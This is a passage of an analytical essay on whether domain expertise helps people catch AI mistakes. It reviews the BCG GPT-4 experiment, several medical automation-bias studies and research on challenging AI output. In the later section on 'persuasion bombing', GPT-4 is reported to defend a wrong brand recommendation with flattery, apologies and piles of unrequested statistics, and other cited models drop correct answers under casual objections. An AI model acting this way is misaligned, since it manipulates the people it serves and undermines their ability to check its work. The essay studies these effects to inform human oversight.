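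The graders' scores also raise a doubt about the 18 shoe tasks. Those tasks had no right answers, so quality was measured only by grades, and on the brand case AI raised people's grades whether or not their answers were right. To address this, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had people with training and experience in footwear design grade the shoe answers again. These graders found slightly larger gains, 36% with GPT-4 and 39% with the overview. The researchers take this as strong evidence that AI-generated text had not fooled the original graders. That is reasonable for slogans and product ideas, which an expert can judge by reading them, but regrading would be less reassuring for a claim about the size of the market, which can be well written and still false.

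### Tenure and skill

Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimated how the chance of naming the right brand varied with AI use and with personal characteristics. The most relevant parts of their equation are:

Chance of being right = starting value − 0.145 × (GPT-4) − 0.245 × (GPT-4 and overview) + 0.109 × (solved the baseline case) − 0.118 × (a year or less at BCG) + other characteristics

Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the consultant and 0 otherwise. Consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were therefore about 12 points less likely to be right than those who had been there longer. Those who had solved the baseline case without AI were about 11 points more likely to be right than those who hadn't. Both results are statistically significant.

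The two figures can show that experienced or skilled consultants were right more often, but not that GPT-4's mistake hurt their accuracy less. Both are averages across all three groups, including the one that never saw GPT-4, and the equation subtracts the same 14.5 points for GPT-4 whether the consultant is a newcomer or a veteran.

Testing whether GPT-4 reduced newcomers' accuracy more than their colleagues' would require an extra term that multiplies AI use by tenure or baseline skill. A negative term for newcomers would mean that they lost more. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report no such term, and including one would probably not have settled the matter. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that the losses of newcomers and others would have to differ by about 17 points to be statistically significant, which is nearly as large as the average loss.

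Candelon and colleagues write that AI helped on the shoe tasks and did harm on the brand case at every level of baseline proficiency, and that both effects tended to be larger for people with lower scores. The top-ranked consultants did 17% worse with GPT-4 on the brand case, compared with 23% for everyone. This is the only sign in the experiment that skilled people lost less, and it is weak. Candelon and colleagues describe the pattern without a statistical test, and six percentage points is a small difference for groups of this size. Graders also marked the business cases only as right or wrong, which gives little basis for ranking people.

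The other results in the equation are also a reason for caution about tenure. Native English speakers were about 10 points less likely to be right than other consultants, a statistically significant difference nearly as large as the effect of being new to the firm. There is no obvious reason why fluency should hurt in a task that depends on reading interviews closely. With several characteristics in one equation and only 373 people, some of the differences may be due to chance.

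The experiment tested the effect of AI experience even less. Openness to new technology made almost no difference to whether people were right. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also asked how familiar consultants were with AI tools, how often they used ChatGPT and how well they understood language models. Adjusting for these answers left the effect of GPT-4 unchanged. That rules out chance differences between the groups in AI experience, but it doesn't show whether experienced users were harder to mislead.

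All the participants were early in their careers, so the experiment doesn't compare experts with novices in the usual sense. "Low tenure" only separates people in their first year from people who had been at the firm somewhat longer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that more senior managers might respond differently. A partner with 20 years of experience in retail might notice at once that the interviews undercut the figures, or might never open the interviews because they are used to reading summaries.

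The experiment does show that knowing how to solve the problem wasn't enough to protect people from GPT-4's mistakes. Consultants do this kind of work for a living and mostly got the answer right on their own, but they got it wrong far more often with GPT-4. Most of those it misled could have found the right brand without it.

### How far the result can be stretched

BCG and the researchers designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would fail, and adjusted it over several rounds of testing. The 19-point loss therefore measures how much harm a wrong answer does, but doesn't measure how often consultants get wrong answers at work. Comparing it with the gains on the shoe tasks can't show whether AI helps or hurts consultants overall.

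Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the use of a single case an inherent limitation. A feature of this case, such as how noticeable the important interview remarks were, could have made the loss unusually large or small. The researchers registered their design and main analyses in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked a flattering result. But they did not mention a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail in the registration, so their interpretation came later.

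The one-hour limit is a less serious objection. Consultants could submit their notes early, and those working without AI took 38 minutes on average, so most people had time to reread the interviews. The firm also rewarded them for quality, not speed. If anything, people should check less carefully in an office, where they have real deadlines and several other projects.

Consultants may have relied on GPT-4 more than usual because they knew they were in a study of AI. They had volunteered after an email from BCG's chief executive about research on generative AI, and about 98% of those who got GPT-4 used it. Someone working on a similar case outside a study might not use AI at all, though that was more likely in 2023 than it is now, when many firms expect their staff to use it.

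More fundamentally, the experiment can't measure discernment, because the brand case made GPT-4's first answer wrong for everyone. To measure it, the researchers would have needed to add a version of the case in which GPT-4's answer was right and count how many consultants rejected that answer.

On the shoe tasks, some consultants may have made the opposite error, rejecting good output. Candelon and colleagues measured how far each consultant's final text departed from GPT-4's draft. For every 10% increase in that distance, the text ranked about 17 percentile points lower in quality. They conclude that people mistrust AI where it is useful and trust it too much where it is not. But different consultants did the two sets of tasks, so the experiment could not show whether the same person makes both mistakes. Consultants may also have rewritten more when GPT-4 gave them a poor draft, in which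 case the rewriting would be a result of low quality as well as a possible cause.

Candelon and colleagues therefore advise firms to treat AI output as a plausible final draft on tasks that AI has mastered, checking it against their own standards and leaving most of it unchanged. This is sensible for someone who knows which tasks those are, but the brand case shows how hard that can be to know. GPT-4 was good at making the argument persuasive but bad at choosing the brand, and the persuasive argument and the poor choice appeared in the same paragraphs of a single note.

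### Where the frontier is now

The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and AI companies have since released several generations of better models. A current model might get the brand right, because GPT-4 could already do so when a consultant prompted it to think the problem through, and newer models reason at length before answering without being asked. If the model's first answer were right, access to AI would presumably help with this case, and consultants who accepted that answer without much thought would do very well.

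BCG's follow-up, *Pushing GenAIs Limits to Expand Capabilities* (2024), found that AI could help consultants with work they had not trained for. Generalist consultants who used generative AI to write data-cleaning code scored 86% of the benchmark set by the firm's data scientists, a 49-point improvement. But a consultant who can't write such code without AI will also find it hard to check, whereas the consultants on the brand case had the skill to catch the mistake.

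The frontier has not moved at the same speed for every kind of task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI developer, who wrote in 2025 that models improve most sharply in and around areas where a computer can verify the answers during training. Code and mathematics are two such areas. A computer can't as easily verify whether an executive's remark should change how a sales table is read, so progress on that kind of judgement may be slower.

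Patel and colleagues' more recent test used different tasks, business-school questions, but its results are consistent with this. The best model covered most of the expected points but left something out of about half its answers. Overlooking a remark in an interview is the same kind of omission.

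## What domain knowledge adds: novices and experts facing the same AI output

The BCG experiment didn't compare experts with novices. To measure what knowledge of a subject adds, researchers have to give the same AI output to people with and without that knowledge. The clearest comparisons come from medicine, where training and specialty give a rough ranking of expertise and senior specialists can usually agree on the right answer. But these experiments mostly record whether a doctor ended up right, and they provide little evidence of how anyone noticed a mistake. Researchers can learn more about that by listening to specialists while they read.

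### How specialists notice mistakes

Martin-Boyle and colleagues watched ten scientists think aloud as they read an AI system's answers about their papers. The scientists had also written the questions, so they usually had an answer in mind before they saw the system's. One had asked what a diffractive optic is. The system answered that the device changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The scientist objected that these are other processes and that the device works by diffraction, as its name suggests. The system's definition sounds like one from a textbook, and a newcomer would have had nothing to compare it with.

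Having an expected answer also helps readers catch mistakes when the AI's answer is internally consistent. In an earlier round of the research, the system took "BVI noise" to mean "Boundary Value Problem" noise instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction" noise, a term from the study of aircraft noise. It then discussed the wrong kind of sound source, so a reader looking for contradictions within the answer might not have found any.

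A sense of which numbers are plausible helps catch large errors, such as the growth figure in the heat-pump report, but is much less help with small ones. One of the system's answers gave differences between certain test results of less than 2% in one comparison and as much as 16% in another, when the paper's figures ranged from 1% to 14%. Both versions are believable, and even an author of the paper might have to look up which is right.

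Omissions take the most domain knowledge to catch. When a scientist asked about the main limitations of a modelling approach, the system discussed computing time and complexity but left out the exponential growth in the number of combinations, which causes all the other difficulties. Another answer correctly listed four measurements of a microphone's performance but omitted the conditions under which the engineers had made them, and specialists considered the list misleading as a result. One of the ten scientists found omissions especially worrying because someone who hasn't read a paper closely can't tell that an answer has ignored an important section of it.

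The table shows how many of the ten scientists reported some of these faults, first unaided and then while working through a checklist.

| Fault in the answer | Unaided | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Left out important references | 2 | 3 |
| Ignored one of several papers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |

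The scientists readily noticed claims that conflicted with their understanding of the work. But few people remember how many tables their paper has, so an invented table number is unlikely to stand out. In the earlier round, the system cited table 19 of a paper with four tables. Anyone could have caught that by opening the paper, even without expertise in the field. The same is true of the invented citations that nearly all of the ten scientists overlooked at first.

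These counts aren't hit rates, because each scientist asked different questions and some may never have received an answer with an invented table number. The scientists were also reviewing AI summaries of their own papers, which hardly anyone does at work, so they were unusually well prepared.

### Scientists and a model developer

Before those interviews, Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared how two scientists and a model developer described the faults in 68 answers. The developer specialised in language technology and had no particular knowledge of the papers' subjects. Of the 49 labels they used in total, the scientists and the developer shared 20, the scientists alone used 15 and the developer alone used 14.

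The scientists' own labels included wrong notation, vagueness, and small omissions that would mislead a reader. The developer's labels included overlooked tables and figures, ignored sections, and references to the wrong equation. One question was how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The system described a later test and left out the main one, which came first. The scientist and the developer both labelled the answer incomplete, but only the scientist recorded that it also got the sequence of events wrong.

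Subject knowledge and AI experience appear to contribute about equally, but the numbers don't measure who would have caught more errors. The labels describe comments the scientists had already written on every answer, so the developer knew what a specialist had objected to. Each label also counts once, however many errors it covers. It is safer to conclude that the two kinds of experience lead people to look for different problems. Someone who builds these systems knows that they often fail to read tables, and a scientist knows which missing detail would ruin an experiment.

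### Mammograms with false suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating they believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

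| | Inexperienced (11) | Moderately experienced (11) | Very experienced (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Difference | 59.9 points | 56.5 points | 36.8 points |

When the AI's suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though they still got most of those mammograms wrong. This very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Moderately experienced radiologists did little better than the inexperienced ones when the AI was wrong.

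So the very experienced radiologists were more accurate than the inexperienced ones when the AI was wrong. It is harder to say whether wrong suggestions also lowered their accuracy less, because nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions. The difference in the bottom row combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, and right suggestions probably help inexperienced radiologists more. Suppose that without AI the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 45% of the mammograms correctly and the very experienced 70%. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered each group's accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Under other assumptions, the inexperienced group's accuracy would have fallen much more.

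The experiment gives some evidence that very experienced radiologists were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They rejected a correct suggestion and gave a wrong rating 18% of the time, compared with 20% for inexperienced radiologists. They also corrected far more errors, which greater suspicion alone would not achieve without also making them reject more good advice. Counting only the rejections that ended in the right rating, d′ was about 0.8 for the very experienced group and about 0 for the inexperienced group. The true values are higher, particularly if inexperienced radiologists often rejected a wrong suggestion and then chose another wrong rating. The size of the advantage is also uncertain because the very experienced group had only five people.

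*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice because the system was simulated. The AI was also wrong in 30% of the later cases. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so even the veterans' 45.5% could be too high for a more accurate system.

### Chest X-rays read by radiologists and other doctors

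*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients using an X-ray, a short description and advice, which was wrong for two patients. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI.

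Radiologists rejected wrong advice more often than the other doctors did. Among radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice and 28% rejected neither, compared with 17% and 42% of the other doctors. This works out at an accuracy with wrong advice of about 50% for radiologists and 38% for the others. With right advice, accuracy was about 90% and 75%. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was similar for both groups, at about 40 percentage points for radiologists and 38 for the others, so the gap alone doesn't show the radiologists' advantage.

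The radiologists therefore rejected more of the wrong advice and less of the right advice than the other doctors did, even though the two groups' losses were similar. Again counting only rejections that led to the right diagnosis, d′ comes to about 1.3 for the radiologists and about 0.4 for the other doctors.

The doctors' ratings of the advice fit this. Radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower in quality than right advice, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 points lower.

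Even so, more than a quarter of the radiologists followed wrong advice both times. Radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate overall, but none of the characteristics Gaube and colleagues measured significantly predicted who would always be misled. Wrong advice was especially harmful on X-rays where the problem lay behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where doctors often overlook it. Knowing about these blind spots may be one of the more useful parts of a specialist's knowledge, because a doctor who knows about them can check them regardless of the advice.

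### Mistakes that medical software really made

Both of those experiments used advice made up by people. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used errors from commercial software that looks for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the arteries of the brain. Nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, read 20 brain scans twice, with and without the software's marks, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm.

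This design includes the comparison missing from the mammogram experiment. The table shows how often the radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm where the software had wrongly marked one.

| | Without AI | With the false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

All three groups started with about the same accuracy, so that can't explain the beginners' larger loss. The beginners also recommended a further MRI scan for 21 of 30 false marks, compared with 9 of 30 when they read the same places unaided. The very experienced radiologists recommended slightly fewer.

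This is the best evidence here that expertise can protect against loss, although it depends on three people at each level of experience. The very experienced radiologists read the scans 23% faster with the software, so they weren't simply ignoring it. They also missed only 3% of the real aneurysms with it.

The beginners made mistakes with the software, but they also found every aneurysm, compared with 69% without it. A hospital that worried only about false marks might take the software away from beginners, who benefited from it most.

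An AI's mistake may be harder to catch when it overlooks something than when it marks something falsely. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news article, reports that readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag the cancers. The readers also looked at those cancers less often and more briefly. A false mark draws a specialist's eyes to the place where their knowledge can correct it. Kim and colleagues chose their scans for the marks the software had made, so they didn't test whether experience helps when a mark is missing.

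### Residents and estimates labelled as AI

Domain knowledge seems to protect almost completely against AI mistakes in one experiment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (October 2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast cases, written by ChatGPT and checked by two radiologists. Each case included an "AI estimated malignancy risk", which was reasonable for half of the trainees and too high or too low by at least 33 percentage points for the other half. Ten trainees were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

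| | Early trainees | Advanced trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Right next step for the patient, good estimate | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| Right next step for the patient, bad estimate | 45.3% | 89.3% |
| Right BI-RADS group, good estimate | 57.3% | 88.0% |
| Right BI-RADS group, bad estimate | 38.7% | 85.3% |

Bad estimates reduced early trainees' accuracy in choosing the next step by 32 points and advanced trainees' by 1.4. Advanced trainees were also more likely to be right when the estimate was good, so they weren't just contradicting the AI more often. The same calculation as before gives a d′ of about 2.6 for advanced trainees and 0.6 for early trainees. For malignant cases, early trainees chose the right next step 92% of the time with a good estimate and 48% with a bad one.

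These mistakes were probably easier to catch than the mammogram ones, since a few years of training is unlikely to protect people better than the mammogram veterans' 15 years. The trainees saw no images. They read a written report of findings designed to fit one diagnosis, next to an estimate that belonged to another. Someone who knows what the findings usually mean only has to notice that the estimate doesn't match. Reading a real mammogram takes more judgement, and a suggested rating can influence what the radiologist thinks they see.

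Advanced trainees typically rated their confidence in the bad estimates at 1 out of 5, while early trainees rated theirs at 3. We would expect this gap if the advanced trainees had worked out their own answer and found it far from the AI's. The experiment is therefore good evidence that specialists reject large errors in a summary of facts they understand, but weaker evidence about subtle errors.

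Much of the discernment in these medical experiments may be ordinary diagnostic skill. A doctor who can read an X-ray without help will agree with right advice and disagree with wrong advice, without having to judge the advice itself. When Berger and colleagues looked only at cases where an AI contradicted a person's first answer, they found no systematic difference in discernment between high and low performers. Specialists may be no better than others at assessing AI output, and may have an advantage mainly because they start from a better answer. If so, the advantage should shrink when they read the AI's answer before forming their own. In both the mammogram and X-ray experiments, the advice came with the case, and many specialists followed it when it was wrong.

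### Experts who turn down good advice

Knowledge can also make people too reluctant to change their minds. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people to make numerical estimates and let them revise their estimates after seeing advice. Lay people generally gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals, who made forecasts regularly, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

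In this case, the professionals rejected advice too readily, and their experience didn't make up for it. The advice was good, so the result doesn't show how they would have handled bad advice. Experienced recruiters also rejected slightly more of a perfect AI's advice than less experienced ones did.

Doctors' reluctance to trust AI advice seems to depend on how researchers measure it. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often as advice from a colleague. The same research group later gave 222 doctors only correct advice, with or without a mark on the X-ray showing where the problem was (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). This time, radiologists rated the two sources about equally, and they were more confident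 in their diagnosis when they thought the advice came from an AI.

The marks raised the other doctors' accuracy by 5.7 points and the radiologists' by 3.4, though only the other doctors' gain was statistically significant. With marked X-rays, the other doctors did about as well as the radiologists. As with the mammograms, specialist knowledge made little difference when the advice was right and easy to follow. An employer who measures staff only when the AI performs well could conclude that specialists are no longer worth paying for.

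One trial suggests that doctors can also leave a lot of good advice from a language model unused. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested how well doctors in general specialties reasoned about written cases with and without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 participants included 26 fully trained doctors and 24 residents. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

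The doctors may have seen the right answer and rejected it, as the professionals studied by Logg and colleagues did. But they also had to decide what to ask the model, and a doctor who asked a narrow question may never have seen its best answer. The scores alone can't separate these explanations, so the trial is only suggestive evidence that experts discount good advice.

### Experience in the wrong field

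A doctor with 20 years of practice can be close to a beginner on a case from another specialty. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, researchers gave five cases of rare blood disease to 28 doctors in four groups of seven. Two groups were blood specialists, one was doctors who had just finished their general training, and one was established doctors from other specialties. Before they saw any AI output, the last two groups both scored significantly worse than the blood specialists.

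After the doctors saw a language model's list of possible diagnoses, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. With seven people in each group and only five cases, that result doesn't show that the groups had become equally good. The comparison also combines the help from right suggestions with any harm from wrong ones, so we can't tell from it whether the blood specialists were better at spotting the model's mistakes.

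*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) found a similar pattern in stroke treatment decisions. Support from a language model raised non-specialists' accuracy from 60% to 85% and junior specialists' from 67% to 83%. It multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 4.0 for junior non-specialists and 3.2 for senior ones, a small difference given the uncertainty in these estimates. The most expert specialists improved too little to rule out chance, probably because they were already making good decisions. On this task, knowledge of strokes mattered much more than seniority.

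The people who gain most from an AI's correct answers may also be the least able to notice its mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with incorrect AI output more often. It also cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to check. A heart specialist may be used to being right but will find an answer about rare blood disease hard to check. A consulting partner who moves from retail to energy is in the same position with the heat-pump report.

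Seniority within a specialty sometimes makes no clear difference to how much people benefit from AI output. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing a language model's output. The benefit did not differ significantly between intermediate and senior doctors (p = 0.10). According to the paper, this does not show that they benefited equally, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. The study also left out junior doctors, among whom a difference would be easiest to find.

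### Small businesses with an AI mentor

Outside medicine, researchers often can't say which advice was right, but they can measure what happened to the people who received it. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave some an AI mentor, based on GPT-4, to consult over WhatsApp, and the others a standard business guide. On average, the mentor made no clear difference to business results. But compared with similar owners without the mentor, those whose businesses had been doing well did roughly 15% better, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did roughly 8% worse.

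One possible explanation is that the stronger owners were better at selecting advice. A language model gives everybody reasonable suggestions, such as lowering prices or advertising more. Whether these are good ideas depends on facts known only to the owner, such as how thin the profit on each sale already is. An owner with a sense of what the business can afford would discard the harmful suggestions. This would be the same discernment as in the X-ray experiment, except that someone unfamiliar with the business couldn't find an error in the advice.

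Other explanations also fit the results. Weaker owners may have brought harder problems to the mentor, as an early draft of the paper proposed. Or they may have chosen suggestions as well as stronger owners did but lacked the money and staff to carry them out properly. Past business performance also depends on luck, location and capital, so it's a rougher measure of expertise than a medical specialty. To measure selection alone, researchers would have to give strong and weak owners the same suggestions, including some known to be bad for their particular business, and record which ones they choose.

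The experiment is still useful because it measures consequences over months of real work. AI helped the weaker performers catch up in the stroke and blood-disease studies, but it apparently widened the gap in Kenya. Each medical case had an answer that the AI often got right, so simply following the AI was a good strategy for a novice. Business advice has to be adapted to the circumstances, and a novice who follows it as given can end up worse off.

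### The comparisons side by side

The table gives the more expert group's figure first. "Loss" means how much lower accuracy was with wrong advice than with right advice, except for Kim and colleagues, who compared readings with and without AI.

| Study | Measure of expertise | Type of error | Level: correct when the AI was wrong | Loss | False alarms: right output rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
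| Dratsch and colleagues | Experience reading mammograms | Invented wrong ratings | 46% and 20% | 37 and 60 points | 18% and 20% |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | Radiologist or other doctor | Wrong advice written by people | About 50% and 38% | 40 and 38 points | About 10% and 25% |
| Kim and colleagues | Experience in brain imaging | False marks made by real software | 63% and 23% certain that nothing was there | 0 and 40 points | 3% and 0% of aneurysms missed |
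| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Stage of training | Invented wrong risk estimates | 89% and 45% | 1 and 32 points | 9% and 23% |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Scientist or model developer | Errors the system made itself | No independent comparison | Not measured | Not measured |
| *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* | Specialty and seniority | Errors the model made itself | Combined with cases where the AI was right | Not separated from gains | Not separated |
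| Logg and colleagues | Regular forecaster or lay person | None planted | Not measured | Not measured | Experts gave good advice less weight |
| Otis and colleagues | Past business performance | Unknown | Not measured | Weaker owners did worse, stronger ones better | Not measured |

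## From doubt to correction

In the medical experiments, a doctor who reached the wrong answer may never have noticed the AI's mistake, or may have found the advice odd and followed it anyway. The growth figure in the heat-pump report shows how much has to happen between noticing an error and correcting it.

| Step | What the analyst does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Thinks that 14% growth looks too high | The figure looks normal |
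| Inquiry | Looks up the national statistics | Asks the AI and accepts its explanation |
| Decision to override | Concludes that the AI is wrong | Assumes that the AI had a better source |
| Revision | Changes the figure to 4% and redoes the forecast | Changes the figure but leaves the forecast alone |

Losses compound across the steps from doubt to correction. An analyst who completes each of the four steps 80% of the time corrects only 41% of the errors, though a study that measured only doubt would report a success rate of 80%.

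### Experts who disagreed with the AI and kept their own ratings

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of an AI system of the same name that rates teaching videos, measured doubt and revision separately. Twelve experts from Taiwanese universities, all with a degree and teaching experience, rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first rated the videos without AI. Then they saw the AI's score and reasons for each rating, marked from 1 to 5 how far they agreed, and could change their own score. Some of the AI's scores were fake. The researchers did not tell the experts this, but did tell them that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores.

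The fake scores differed from the AI's real ones by at least two points. Dong and colleagues dropped eight of them because the experts' consensus was unclear or recognising the error required knowledge from outside the video. They compared the remaining 26 fake scores with 80 AI scores that were within a point of the correct rating.

| | Planted errors | Correct AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the AI (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 3.85 |
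| Experts disagreed (1 or 2) | 44% | 10% |
| Experts changed their own rating | 21% | 17% |

The area under the curve was 0.77, so a planted error got lower agreement than a correct score about 77% of the time. The rates of disagreement imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 and a criterion (c) of about 0.7. Experts caught larger errors more often, disagreeing with 29% of the scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

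One researcher decided the correct ratings while able to see the AI's comments, which could have biased the results in the AI's favour. But the area under the curve hardly changed when Dong and colleagues used only the experts' blind ratings as the standard.

Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. In this experiment, that was often the right response, because the ratings were the experts' own, made before they saw the AI's. An expert who had given a video's pacing a 4, and then disagreed with an AI score of 1, had nothing to correct.

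The AI's errors rarely misled the experts. The experts changed about 66 of their 312 ratings on planted errors, and 17% of those changes, about 11 ratings, moved towards the fake score and away from the correct one. That is less than 4% of the 312.

If the AI's scores had gone on record unless an expert disagreed with them, the result would have been much worse: experts with the same opinions would have let 56% of the planted errors through. Many offices work this way. The AI's draft becomes the final document unless a reviewer changes it, so a reviewer who has a doubt but doesn't act on it leaves the error in.

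Keeping one's own rating wasn't always right either. The experts' average error fell from 0.87 points in their blind ratings to 0.73 after they saw the AI's unaltered scores. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so a second look may explain part of the gain. In one biology video, EduPanel flagged that the narration put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

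The participants were experts in teaching, but not necessarily in every subject they rated. The study had no novices, and a careful viewer could recognise its planted errors from the video alone. It therefore can't show whether domain expertise makes people doubt the right things or helps them act on that doubt.

### Asking the AI about its own answer

The easiest way to investigate a doubtful claim is to ask the AI about it in the same chat. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes research by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues on BCG consultants who did this while using GPT-4 for the brand case. Seventy-two of them tried to validate its suggestions by asking for clarification or justification, or by pointing out inconsistencies.

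It isn't clear what share of the consultants pushed back. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, which is exactly how many had GPT-4 for the brand case in the BCG experiment. If the 72 are the ones among them who challenged it, about 30% pushed back. This is an inference, but it fits the number of prompts. Walsh reports 4,339, which would be about 60 each for 72 people or 18 each for 244, and 18 is more plausible because consultants with GPT-4 finished the case in about half an hour on average.

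Randazzo and colleagues call GPT-4's response to consultants' doubts "persuasion bombing". When consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics and arguments for the same brand. If they pushed further, it apologised, complimented them and promised to be thorough, but kept the same conclusion. As the questioning continued, it used a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and friendly language. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and added that "it seems you did not provide any financial data". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 also supplied large amounts of unrequested analysis.

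The answer came from the system whose output the consultant doubted, and it contained no independent evidence. A consultant could still easily mistake the exchange for a successful check, because they had asked a sensible question and got a detailed answer with numbers in it.

Randazzo argues that people are eventually persuaded, or "just simply beaten down enough", to accept the output. To show this, the researchers would need to count the consultants who doubted the wrong brand but recommended it anyway, but Walsh reports no figures for final answers. Across the experiment, most consultants with GPT-4 still named the right brand.

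The chat records show what followed a challenge, but not whether the challenge caused it. If GPT-4 switched brands in some conversations as soon as a consultant objected, those consultants would have had no reason to keep pushing, and the long arguments would come mainly from conversations in which it had not switched. GPT-4 would then seem to resist most when consultants pushed hardest, even if pushing had no effect on its answers. People who ask for a justification also tend to get one. An experiment could settle whether the rhetoric matters by randomly giving some consultants GPT-4's usual reply to a challenge and others a plain list of the evidence for each brand, then comparing which brands they recommend.

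The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) similarly argues that language models imitate how people respond when asked to validate their answers. He also doubts that the case has a correct answer, but this objection is weaker, since most consultants without AI chose the brand that the designers intended. His complaint that the research used GPT-4 from 2023 is harder to dismiss.

Other models have shown almost the opposite fault. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), language models switched to the challenger's answer 56.1% of the time after a fully argued rebuttal and 84.5% of the time after one type of casual objection. A consultant who challenges a model like this may get it to abandon a correct answer.

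A reviewer therefore can't learn much from whether a model keeps its answer when challenged. If the model changes right answers as often as wrong ones, a change is not evidence that the original answer was wrong. If the model gives more arguments for its original answer, they are useful only if the reviewer can check them, which includes looking up each new statistic.

There is better evidence that the sheer quantity of information persuades people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive. After coaching, the experts could match an AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages. The persuaders were trying to change opinions or raise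 donations, so the results don't show how often an AI talks a reviewer out of a justified doubt. But the experiments used much newer systems than GPT-4, so Downes's point about that model's age is no reason to expect less persuasive replies today.

Walsh relays the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat. This would mean going back to the interviews in the brand case and opening the national statistics for the heat-pump report. The researchers also suggest having other AI systems criticise the output. This might help, but AI judges of clinical notes were especially poor at noticing omissions, and the brand case depended on remarks that were easy to leave out.

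Expertise ought to help with inquiry, because someone who knows the subject knows where else to look and can tell a relevant statistic from padding. But Walsh reports no comparison by tenure or skill, and all the consultants in the BCG experiment were early in their careers. Experts might also be more exposed than novices to the AI's arguments, because only someone who doubts an answer starts arguing with it, and experts probably have more doubts.

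### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

People tend to keep their estimates close to the first figure they see, which is called anchoring. An analyst who would have guessed 5% growth might read 14% in an AI's draft, think it too high and settle on 10%. The analyst has doubted the AI's figure and changed it, but the new figure is still badly wrong.

One remedy is for people to write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in animal X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others had to record a provisional answer first.

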